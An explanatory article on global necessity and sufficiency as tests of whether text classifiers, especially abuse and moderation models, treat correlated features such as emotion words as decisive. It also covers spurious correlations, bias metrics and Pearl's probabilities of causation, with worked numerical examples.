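# Global necessity and sufficiency as tests of whether a model has learned a correlation as if it were a cause

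## How a classifier learns from correlations

Global necessity and global sufficiency are two tests of how a feature of an input relates to the input's class. A feature is globally sufficient for a class if every input with the feature belongs to the class, and globally necessary if every input in the class has the feature. Many features fail both tests but still correlate strongly with the class. A program that learns from examples may treat such a feature as decisive, and the two tests help researchers find out whether it does.

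### Scores, thresholds and labels

A binary classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of two classes, such as spam and not spam. It usually computes a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold that someone has chosen. If the score is higher, the input goes in the positive class, which is the class the classifier is meant to detect. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a course on machine learning, gives the example of a filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (legitimate emails in the spam folder) but more false negatives (spam in the inbox). The right threshold depends on which error does more harm.

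Services that screen online posts work the same way. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of several categories, including hate and harassment. In a sample output from OpenAI, a text scores 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence, and only the hate category is flagged.

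To train a classifier, developers collect a large set of inputs, and human annotators give each one a label, the class they judge correct. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) examines abuse classifiers, one of which was trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages and more than 1.8 million from news sites, all labelled by crowd workers. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its scores closer to the labels. The class that the trained model assigns to an input is its prediction, which may differ from the label.

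### Negative emotion and abuse

In this literature, a feature can be any property that an input has or lacks, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a certain length. A feature that people can name and define by examples is a concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues studied how abuse classifiers handle the concept of negative emotion, meaning the presence of words that evoke disgust, anger, sadness or fear.

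Emotion words are a useful clue to whether a post is abusive. In "I know these people. They are disgusting", replacing the last word with another adjective could make the post harmless. But a post can be abusive without an emotion word. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a sentence from a hate speech dataset that asserts, in the neutral tone of a statistical finding, that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur or emotion word. Harmless posts can also contain emotion words, as in an example from Nejadgholi and colleagues: "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed." So an emotion word is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse.

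### The world, the data and the model

The claim "negative emotion goes with abuse" can be about the world, a training set or a trained model. These three claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while another is false.

A feature correlates with a post's correct label when the two occur together more often than they would by chance, which can happen for different reasons. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. "Pizza" correlates with praise because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. Here the confounder is the reviewers' taste, which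 leads them both to write about pizza and to write approvingly.

The way a training set is collected can create correlations that don't exist outside it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of film reviews gathered through a search engine that favours positive reviews of famous films, which makes the word "Titanic" predict a positive label. A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), uses photographs of birds to distinguish these correlations from ones that exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds do tend to appear against water, but a signature that happens to appear mostly on pictures of one kind of bird is an accident of collection. In one widely used early hate speech dataset, as Hartmann and colleagues recount, very few people had written most of the sexist and racist tweets,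 so their habits of phrasing became predictors of hate. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the collection stays biased. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, showed that with any amount of sampling bias, statistically significant correlations of this kind become more likely as the dataset grows.

A model need not use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high for pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second as for other pairs. Yet when that pattern was edited out of the text, the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models trained further for this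 task, showed no reliable dependence on it. RoBERTa's predictions also did not depend on three patterns that BERT used, although both models had learned from the same examples.

Counting how often a feature and a prediction occur together doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, the output correlates perfectly with x₂, even though changing x₂ alone has no effect on it. The relation that matters inside a model is therefore dependence, meaning how the prediction responds when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same.

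### Why training rewards the correlation and testing misses it

Some invented numbers show how a loose correlation in the data can become a strict rule in the predictions. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 posts, distributed like this:

| | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a negative emotion word | 400 | 100 |
| Contains none | 100 | 400 |

A crude model whose only input is whether a post contains an emotion word can give one score, s, to all posts with such a word and another to all posts without. The usual training penalty, the log loss, averages −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s) over the posts with an emotion word, since 80% of them are abusive. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/s = 0.2/(1 − s), so the best score is s = 0.8, the share of abusive posts in that group. By the same reasoning, the best score for the other posts is 0.2.

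At a threshold of 0.5, or any other between 0.2 and 0.8, the model flags every post that has an emotion word and no post that lacks one, even though the labels had many exceptions in both directions. Other thresholds don't reproduce those exceptions either, because the model flags nothing above 0.8 and everything below 0.2.

This model classifies 80% of the posts correctly. It will do about as well on a new test set from the same source, because the mixture of posts is the same. But on a forum where people discuss discrimination, and where 90 of every 100 harmless posts contain an emotion word, it will wrongly flag those 90.

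Real classifiers read the whole post and can do much better than 80%, but the same logic applies. Training uses whatever features in the data lower the penalty, and the penalty doesn't distinguish a feature that makes a post abusive from one that merely accompanies abuse. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small neural network and pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort the pictures by shape, but sorting by position works equally well on such data, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

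The usual way of testing a classifier could not have revealed this. Developers typically split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so every correlation in the training set also appears in the test set. Geirhos and colleagues point out that test scores cannot be used to distinguish the three rules as long as the test pictures come from the same source.

A feature's predictive value also only partly determines whether a model will rely on it. Experiments with image models in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that making a feature easier to extract could increase a model's reliance on it beyond what its predictive value would justify. An emotion word is presumably about as easy to extract as anything in a text, but working out who is saying it, about whom and for what purpose is much harder.

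Developers can weaken a misleading correlation by changing the training data, but they have to notice it first. OpenAI found that its model tended to classify sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish" as hateful. It therefore generated examples that were hateful because the subject was a demographic group, and others that were safe because the subject was an object, such as a "black blanket". Because the same wording then appeared under both labels, the wording alone became less predictive. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version of the model from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure of how well its scores pick out hateful content across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

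### What counts as an error

A good abuse classifier need not ignore emotion words altogether, although Gardner and colleagues come close to a general principle that it should. They assume that in a language understanding problem no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own, because context can always change what the feature contributes. They therefore count every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious. Eisenstein objects that this treats "pizza" and "amazing" the same way. He also shows that a label can depend on a word that does not correlate with it. If writers negated exactly half of their adjectives, in positive and negative reviews alike, "delicious" would correlate with neither kind of review, but swapping it for "disappointing" would still reverse the meaning of its sentence.

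Eisenstein's position looks right for negative emotion. Joshi and colleagues make the point with the word "not", which human readers need as much as models do. A model's output should depend on "not", but the model goes wrong when it ignores the other words that matter, for example by calling a review negative whenever "not" appears. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the training data may be confounded, so that "not" appears mostly in negative reviews for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Or the data may be fine, but the model has not learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative.

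The common term "shortcut" does not fit emotion words well. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training, but emotion words still help after training. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore use the term "false global sufficiency", which means that a model treats a relevant and useful feature as enough for a prediction when it is not enough for the label.

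Emotion words can affect a classifier's score without the classifier being at fault. As Janzing and colleagues remark, a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer, and any feature of the input can in principle make a difference. To find a fault, we need to check whether the prediction depends on the feature in the same way as the label does. An emotion word makes some posts abusive and leaves others harmless, depending on the surrounding text. If the word pushes a model toward the same prediction in every context, the prediction depends on the word differently than the label does, even if the model agrees with the annotators on most posts.

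A classifier with a false rule about emotion words is likely to misjudge people's posts about their own mistreatment, because it is hard to describe discrimination without negative words. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) included a field study of a neighbourhood social network, which found that five widely used moderation algorithms and human users all disproportionately flagged posts about being targets of racism. The study does not isolate emotion words as the reason. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such posts suppressed had a worse view of the community and of their own place in it.

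The opposite error harms other people. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that all five missed too much hate that used no explicit terms and flagged too many posts that argued against hate. One of the five, Perspective, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. If its classifier relies on emotion words, a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more posts like the one about melanin will first flag more posts that say "they are oppressed".

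## Global necessity and sufficiency as rules without exceptions

Global sufficiency and global necessity are claims about every input, so a single exception refutes either one, however good a clue the feature is. Suppose that 10,000 posts, half of them abusive, divide in the same proportions as the training set in the earlier example:

| | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a negative emotion word | 4,000 | 1,000 |
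| Contains none | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The odds of abuse are 4 to 1 for posts with an emotion word and 1 to 4 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 16. The correlation between the word and the label is (4,000 × 4,000 − 1,000 × 1,000) / 5,000² = 0.6, where 1 would mean they always occur together. Yet 1,000 harmless posts contain an emotion word, so the word is not sufficient for abuse, and 1,000 abusive posts contain none, so it is not necessary.

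### The four relations

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) defines these relations with sets. Let C be the set of inputs that have a concept and T the set of inputs in a class. The concept is sufficient for the class if C is a subset of T, and necessary if T is a subset of C. The paper also calls a concept "negative necessary" if C and T share no members, so that the class requires the concept's absence, and "negative sufficient" if every input belongs to C or T or both, so that the concept's absence guarantees the class.

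Each relation holds when one particular cell of a two-by-two table is empty. Here the concept is fever and the class is a diagnosis of flu, an example adapted from the same paper:

| Relation | In sets | Empty cell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | C ⊆ T | Concept without class | Everyone with a fever gets the diagnosis |
| Necessary | T ⊆ C | Class without concept | Everyone with the diagnosis has a fever |
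| Negative necessary | C ∩ T = ∅ | Both | No one with a fever gets the diagnosis |
| Negative sufficient | C ∪ T = all inputs | Neither | Everyone without a fever gets the diagnosis |

The table of posts has no empty cell, so none of the four relations holds between emotion words and abuse. Relations without exceptions are easier to construct than to find. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili constructed some by printing "dog" on every dog photograph in a collection and "cat" on every cat photograph. The caption "dog" was then necessary and sufficient for the label "dog", and the caption "cat" was negative necessary and negative sufficient for it.

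T can be the set of inputs with a certain label or the set with a certain prediction. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili use predictions, because they want to know whether everyone a network classifies as a doctor is wearing a lab coat, whatever real doctors wear. We need both sets to find a false rule, because a rule is false only if it holds for the predictions and fails for the labels.

A relation can also hold for trivial reasons. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, define a global necessary reason for a class as a condition that every input in the predicted class satisfies. A condition true of all inputs, such as "the post contains at least one character", is therefore necessary for every class and explains nothing. A feature that never occurs is sufficient for every class, since it has no exceptions. Calautti and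 colleagues look for the necessary conditions that the fewest inputs satisfy, because these are the most informative. For example, if a lending model approves only men, being male is necessary for approval, and finding that condition exposes the bias.

At the other extreme, every classifier has a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for its prediction, namely a list of all the inputs it puts in the class. But this list can be exponentially long, and no one could learn much from it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, face the same problem with numerical inputs, where the exact region that leads to a prediction usually has a very complicated shape. They therefore search for a simpler region that is sufficient and necessary with high probability. The two tests are useful for a similar reason, because they show whether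 something as simple as an emotion word comes close to being necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

Proving that a rule has no exceptions is much harder than refuting it. Fifty yes-or-no features already give about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Calautti and colleagues show that for some simple classifiers, a computer can check a necessary condition quickly without trying every input. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers look for exceptions in a sample. If a model flags all of 300 randomly chosen posts that contain an emotion word, about 1% of such posts could still be exceptions, because a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time.

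Set containment also has no causal direction. "C is sufficient for T" and "T is necessary for C" describe the same containment. If a model flags every post with an emotion word, then the flag is, by definition, necessary for the emotion word, although the writer chose the word before the model flagged the post. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that exchanging one statement for the other is valid for logical conditions but not for causes.

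### From rules to proportions

Almost no interesting feature passes either test in its strict form, so measuring how often each rule holds is more useful. Watson and colleagues measure sufficiency by P(outcome | feature), the share of inputs with the feature that have the outcome, and necessity by P(feature | outcome), the share of inputs with the outcome that have the feature. (They call these the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity, but those names usually refer to the counterfactual quantities PS and PN.) For the 10,000 posts, both are 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8.

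The sufficiency and necessity of an emotion word are, respectively, the precision and recall of a classifier that flags a post if and only if it contains one. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 4,000 / 5,000, and recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches. If the outcome is a model's prediction instead of the label, precision and recall measure how well the word alone predicts what the model will output.

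Necessity and sufficiency both differ from correlation. Suppose a rare slur appears in 50 of the 10,000 posts and all 50 are abusive. Its sufficiency is 1, but its necessity is only 0.01 and its correlation with the label is about 0.07. So a rule can have no exceptions even when the correlation is weak. The emotion word has a strong correlation with the label, but each of its two rules has a thousand exceptions.

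Sufficiency also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose that, on another forum, emotion words still appear in 80% of abusive posts and 20% of harmless ones, but only 500 of 10,000 posts are abusive. Then 400 abusive posts and 1,900 harmless posts contain an emotion word. The odds ratio is still 16 and necessity is still 0.8, but sufficiency falls to 400 / 2,300, or 0.17. A figure for global sufficiency therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers, which is why Watson and colleagues include the distribution of inputs in their definition.

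Real datasets show how far the two measures can diverge. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted slurs and swear words in three collections of social media posts that people had labelled as abusive, offensive or normal. If we treat abusive and offensive posts as one class, their counts give these results:

| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
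| AbuseEval | 15% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Founta | 32% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Davidson | 99% | 0.84 | 0.998 |

The Founta dataset is close to the invented example. In AbuseEval, a keyword is a fairly reliable sign of abusive or offensive language, but two thirds of abusive or offensive posts have no keyword. In Davidson, the almost perfect necessity of keywords is of the trivial kind, since 96% of the normal posts also contain one. The sufficiency of 0.84 is hardly more informative, because 83% of all posts in the dataset are abusive or offensive.

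The Davidson dataset also shows that two logically equivalent rules can hold for very different proportions of the cases they cover. "Every post with a keyword is abusive or offensive" is equivalent to "every normal post lacks a keyword", but the first is true of 84% of the posts it covers and the second of only 4%. Watson and colleagues warn that this can happen once a rule has exceptions, and that one proportion doesn't determine the other.

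### One post and all posts

A feature that fails as a global rule can still determine the label in a single case. In "I know these people. They are disgusting", the emotion word "disgusting" is locally necessary for the abusive label, because replacing it with "early" would make the post harmless. To test local sufficiency, we keep the word and change the text around it. "I have met these people. They are disgusting" is still abusive, but "I know these sandwiches. They are disgusting" is not. Whether the word is locally sufficient therefore depends on which changes we allow. If we allow any post that contains the word, local sufficiency becomes global sufficiency.

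Much of the research on explaining predictions is about local questions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) describes a test for language models that give answers such as risk scores. The researchers keep one feature of a case, remove or mask the other features they can change, submit the altered case three times and count how often the model repeats its original answer. A high count means that the feature was enough in that case, given the parts of the input that stayed fixed, but it may not be enough in other cases.

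Some researchers use "global" in other senses. In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), a feature's global score is the average size of its local scores, which can differ from the share of cases in which a rule holds. Of the 5,000 abusive posts, 4,000 contain an emotion word. If deleting that word would make each of those 4,000 posts harmless, its local necessity would average 1 across them. Its global necessity would still be 0.8, because the other 1,000 abusive posts have no emotion word.

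Calautti and colleagues contrast their definition with one by Bassan, Amir and Katz, who call a feature globally necessary if changing it changes the class of every input. Suppose the only possible reviews are "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Adding or removing "not" always changes the class, so "not" is globally necessary in Bassan, Amir and Katz's sense. It is not necessary for a positive review in the containment sense, because "good" is positive without it.

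### Three classifiers on the same posts

We can't detect a false rule by comparing the feature's sufficiency for the prediction with its sufficiency for the label. If the word is 80% sufficient for both abuse and a flag, the model would appear to give it the right weight. Three imaginary classifiers show why the comparison fails.

The "lookup" classifier, like the crude model described earlier, flags exactly the posts that contain an emotion word. The "contextual" classifier uses the whole post and makes mistakes on 10% of the posts in every cell of the table. The "lottery" classifier checks only for an emotion word and then draws lots, flagging a random 80% of the posts that contain one and a random 20% of the rest. They flag these numbers of posts:

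| | Lookup | Contextual | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, with emotion word (4,000) | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| Harmless, with emotion word (1,000) | 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Abusive, without (1,000) | 0 | 900 | 200 |
| Harmless, without (4,000) | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| **Sufficiency for a flag** | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| **Necessity for a flag** | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 90% | 68% |

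The lookup classifier stands out because both of its figures are 1.00. But the lottery classifier, the least accurate of the three, exactly matches the labels' figures. It does not use context, and it wrongly flags 800 of the 1,000 harmless posts that contain an emotion word. The contextual classifier is the most accurate, yet its figures are further from 0.8 because, among posts with emotion words, it misses more flags than it wrongly adds.

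Among posts with an emotion word, let a be the share of abusive posts that a model flags, and h the share of harmless posts that it flags. Because 80% of the posts with an emotion word are abusive, the word's sufficiency for a flag is 0.8a + 0.2h. This equals 0.8 for both a perfect classifier, with a = 1 and h = 0, and the lottery classifier, with a = h = 0.8. It also equals 0.8 for a model with a = 0.75 and h = 1, which misses a quarter of the abusive posts and flags every harmless one. Because different values of a and h can give the same sufficiency, a model can match the labels' figure while misclassifying many individual posts.

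### Sufficiency that is false

Under Nejadgholi and colleagues' strict definition, a model shows false global sufficiency when it flags every input that contains the concept, even though the concept alone is not enough for the label. The lookup classifier does this. Real models rarely go that far, and Nejadgholi and colleagues compare classifiers by how close they come.

This fault shows up in the harmless posts that contain the feature. A model that understands the context and a model that only spots an emotion word should both flag abusive posts containing the word, so those flags don't show which kind of model it is. The more strongly a feature predicts abuse, the more the abusive posts dominate the average. If 95% of the posts with some feature were abusive, the feature's sufficiency for a flag would be 0.95 in a perfect classifier and 1.00 in a lookup classifier. The scores would differ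 by only 0.05, even though the perfect classifier flags none of the harmless posts with the feature and the lookup classifier flags all of them.

The share of harmless posts with the feature that a model flags still needs to be compared with two other rates. The first is the rate for abusive posts with the feature, which shows whether the model distinguishes them from the harmless ones. The lookup classifier flags 100% of both groups and the lottery classifier flags 80% of both, while the contextual classifier flags 90% of the abusive posts and 10% of the harmless ones. The second is the rate for harmless posts without the feature, because a model that flagged everything would also flag every harmless post with an emotion word, regardless of the word.

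In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) built such comparisons into measures that don't depend on a threshold. They studied comments that mention particular identity groups, but their approach works for any feature. They divide the test data into the four cells and use the AUC, which is the probability that a random abusive post scores higher than a random harmless one. Computing the AUC only on posts with the feature shows whether the model can separate the two classes there. If we treat a flag as a score of 1 and count ties as half, this AUC is 0.9 for the contextual classifier and 0.5, no better than chance, for the other two. On all 10,000 posts, the lookup classifier would still score 0.8.

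Another measure from Borkan and colleagues compares harmless posts that have the feature with abusive posts that lack it. The lookup classifier scores 0 on this measure because it ranks every harmless post with an emotion word above every abusive post without one. Borkan and colleagues restrict each measure to particular cells so that results from the rest of the data can't obscure errors in a small cell.

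In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, whether each of 30,000 comments from news sites was toxic. Human annotators had judged all of them harmless, but GPT-4o flagged 2,263 (7.5%) as toxic. It flagged 49% of the comments that contained an insult, slur or swear word (674 of 1,381), compared with 5.6% of the others. Counting errors alone would have suggested that comments with offensive terms were less likely to be flagged, because 70% of the wrongly flagged comments contained none. But comments without offensive terms were also far more numerous.

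The size of the effect depended on the threshold. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same comments from 1 to 5. When they counted a rating of 3 or more as a flag, it flagged 76% of the harmless comments with offensive terms and 15% of those without. With a cutoff of 4, it flagged 17% and 0.9%. The gap is good evidence that offensive terms are correlated with false alarms, but weaker evidence that they cause them, because comments with such terms may also differ in tone and subject. Some of the flags may be correct, if the annotators overlooked real insults.

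Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 posts (16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. All of these posts were harmless but contained hateful wording, so this error rate comes from the relevant cell. It is far below the 100% of a lookup classifier. But in its explanations for these errors, MiniMax identified the hateful words as a quotation and still counted them against the post. If the explanations are accurate, the model detected the context but gave it too little weight.

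An average over this cell can also hide a rule that applies to only some of its posts. Another model in the same study, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed. A model may therefore handle most harmless uses of a hateful word correctly and still treat the word as sufficient when the speaker's identity is what makes it harmless.

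## Necessity and sufficiency as questions about what would have happened

A feature can pass both tests without causing the outcome. The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is a barometer. When the air pressure drops far enough, the mercury in the barometer falls and a storm follows. If a storm follows every such fall, the fall is sufficient for a storm in the sense of containment. If no storm ever comes without one, the fall is also necessary. But forcing the mercury down wouldn't start a storm, and holding it up wouldn't stop one, because the air pressure is a confounder that causes both the fall and the storm.

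The barometer is a problem for regularity theories, which say that a cause is whatever its effect regularly follows. The most influential version comes from David Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021). Papineau (1978) describes a later refinement, orthodox at the time, in which a cause is one of a set of factors that are jointly sufficient for the effect, none of them redundant. A falling barometer still seems to count as a cause of the storm under this definition, because the fall, together with enough water vapour in the air and nobody tampering with the instrument, reliably precedes a storm. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed defining causes by counterfactuals instead, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Regularity theories have since lost most of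 their following.

### Changing a feature instead of observing it

We need a precise account of what it means to change one thing before we can assign probabilities to counterfactuals. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, starts from a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

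Pearl illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, and either one can make the pavement wet. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who switches it on can't infer either, because doing so overrides the link between the season and the sprinkler. Forcing the mercury down likewise overrides the link between the pressure and the barometer. The equation for the storm doesn't contain the mercury, so forcing it down doesn't change whether the storm comes.

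Let X be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Y₁ is the value that Y would take if we set the feature to present, and Y₀ the value it would take if we set the feature to absent. These are the potential outcomes. Every case has both, but we normally see only one. If a patient took a drug, we see Y₁ and can only guess at Y₀. Cases therefore come in four kinds:

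| Kind of case | Outcome with the feature (Y₁) | Outcome without it (Y₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| Produced | 1 | 0 |
| Prevented | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

### Three probabilities of causation

Pearl defines the probability of necessity as

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

In words, among the cases with both the feature and the outcome, PN is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the feature. The probability of sufficiency concerns the cases that have neither, and is the probability that adding the feature would produce the outcome:

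PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all cases that belong to the "produced" kind, in which the outcome follows the feature both ways:

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0).

A "produced" case has the outcome exactly when it has the feature, so it must have both or neither. Therefore, PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

PN can be 0 even when PS is 1. Pearl describes a firing squad of two perfect marksmen, A and B, who both shoot if the court orders an execution and otherwise hold fire. If the prisoner is dead, A's shot was not necessary, because B's would have killed him anyway, so PN is 0. If the prisoner is alive and nobody has fired, a shot from A would kill him, so PS is 1.

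The difference also explains why people blame a fire on the struck match and not on the oxygen. The fire needed both, so PN is 1 for each. But Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, points out that the match has a much higher PS. When there is no fire and no lit match, oxygen is almost always present, so striking a match would very probably start a fire. Adding oxygen where there is no fire and no oxygen would do nothing unless someone happened to be striking a match.

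PS can differ from the result of an experiment, because an experiment averages over all cases, whereas PS covers only those in which the feature and the outcome were both absent. Suppose that oxygen and struck matches always occur together, in a random half of all cases. An experimenter who strikes a match in every case gets a fire half the time. But any case that originally had no struck match and no fire also had no oxygen, so striking a match could not have started a fire, and PS is 0.

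### How much the data can settle

Even a perfect experiment may not determine PN and PS. In another of Pearl's examples, we bet on heads, someone tosses a fair coin, and we learn that we have won. The coin must have landed heads, so a bet on tails would have lost, and PN is 1. By the same reasoning, PS is 1. Now suppose the bookmaker decides whether we win by looking only at the coin, so we win half the time whatever we bet. Then PN and PS are both 0. In both games we win half of our bets on heads and half of our bets on tails, so assigning the bets at random would not reveal which game we were playing. In the first game, half the cases are "produced" and half "prevented", while in the second, half are "always" and half "never".

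Tian and Pearl (2000), in a paper also titled *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out exactly which values of PN and PS are possible given the data. Observed frequencies alone put no limit on either, so each can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The limits become useful once we assume no confounding, so that the cases with the feature show how all cases would turn out with it, and the cases without it show how all would turn out without it.

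Write p₁ for P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and p₀ for P(Y = 1 | X = 0). Without confounding, p₁ is the share of "always" plus "produced" cases, and p₀ is the share of "always" plus "prevented" cases. Subtracting one from the other shows that the "produced" cases outnumber the "prevented" ones by p₁ − p₀. The "produced" share can't exceed p₁, and it can't exceed 1 − p₀ either, since these cases lack the outcome when they lack the feature. Therefore

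max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Dividing all three parts by p₁ gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds for PS.

An exact answer takes one more assumption, monotonicity, which means that the feature never prevents the outcome. The "prevented" row of the table is then empty, and the lower bounds become the true values:

PNS = p₁ − p₀, PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

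Epidemiologists have long used the formula for PN, which they call the "excess risk ratio", often without stating the two assumptions it needs. Pearl applies the formulas to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah after nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If exposure was unrelated to other causes of leukaemia and protected nobody, PN is about 0.38 and PS about 0.00016. This means there is about a 38% chance that a child who died after high exposure died because of it. Among the less exposed children who survived, high exposure would have killed fewer than two in 10,000.

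### The same posts under two explanations

For the 10,000 posts in the earlier table, p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.2. If nothing confounds emotion words with abuse, PNS lies between 0.6 and 0.8, while PN and PS lie between 0.75 and 1. If adding emotion words also never makes an abusive post harmless, PN and PS both equal 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Three quarters of the abusive posts that contain emotion words would then become harmless if those words were removed.

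Monotonicity is doubtful here because adding an emotion word can make an abusive post non-abusive. For example, "They don't belong here" is abusive, but "It hurts to hear that they don't belong here" is not. At the upper limit, where PN and PS are both 1, 80% of the posts are "produced" and 20% are "prevented", so adding or removing an emotion word would change the label of every post.

The assumption of no confounding matters more. Suppose hostile people write half the posts. They use an emotion word in 87.5% of their posts and are abusive in 90%, while for everyone else the figures are 12.5% and 10%. Within each group, emotion words and abuse are independent, and the abuse lies entirely in the rest of the text. The share of posts with both an emotion word and abuse is then 0.5 × (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1) = 0.4, or 4,000 posts. This matches the table, as do the other three cells. But adding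 or removing an emotion word never changes a label here, so PN and PS are both 0.

An experiment can separate these two explanations. Researchers would add or remove emotion words at random and ask annotators to label the results. If the words do the work, 80% of the posts with one and 20% of the posts without one will be abusive. If the writers' hostility explains everything, both figures will be 50%. Tian and Pearl give formulas that combine such an experiment with the original table. Under monotonicity, but with confounding allowed,

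PN = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1),

PS = (P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y = 1)) / P(X = 0, Y = 0).

PN is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.75 with the first experimental result and (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0 with the second. Without monotonicity, PN could be as high as 0.25 with the second result, because a few "produced" posts could be cancelling out an equal number of "prevented" ones.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show that combining experimental and observational data can reverse a conclusion. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients given a drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 not given it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of 1,000 who don't. The manufacturer can argue from the experiment alone that the drug probably didn't kill a particular user, since the excess risk ratio is only (16 − 14) / 16 = 0.125. Yet the combined data give a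 PN of (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1. The terminally ill had all avoided the drug, so everyone who chose it and died would have lived without it.

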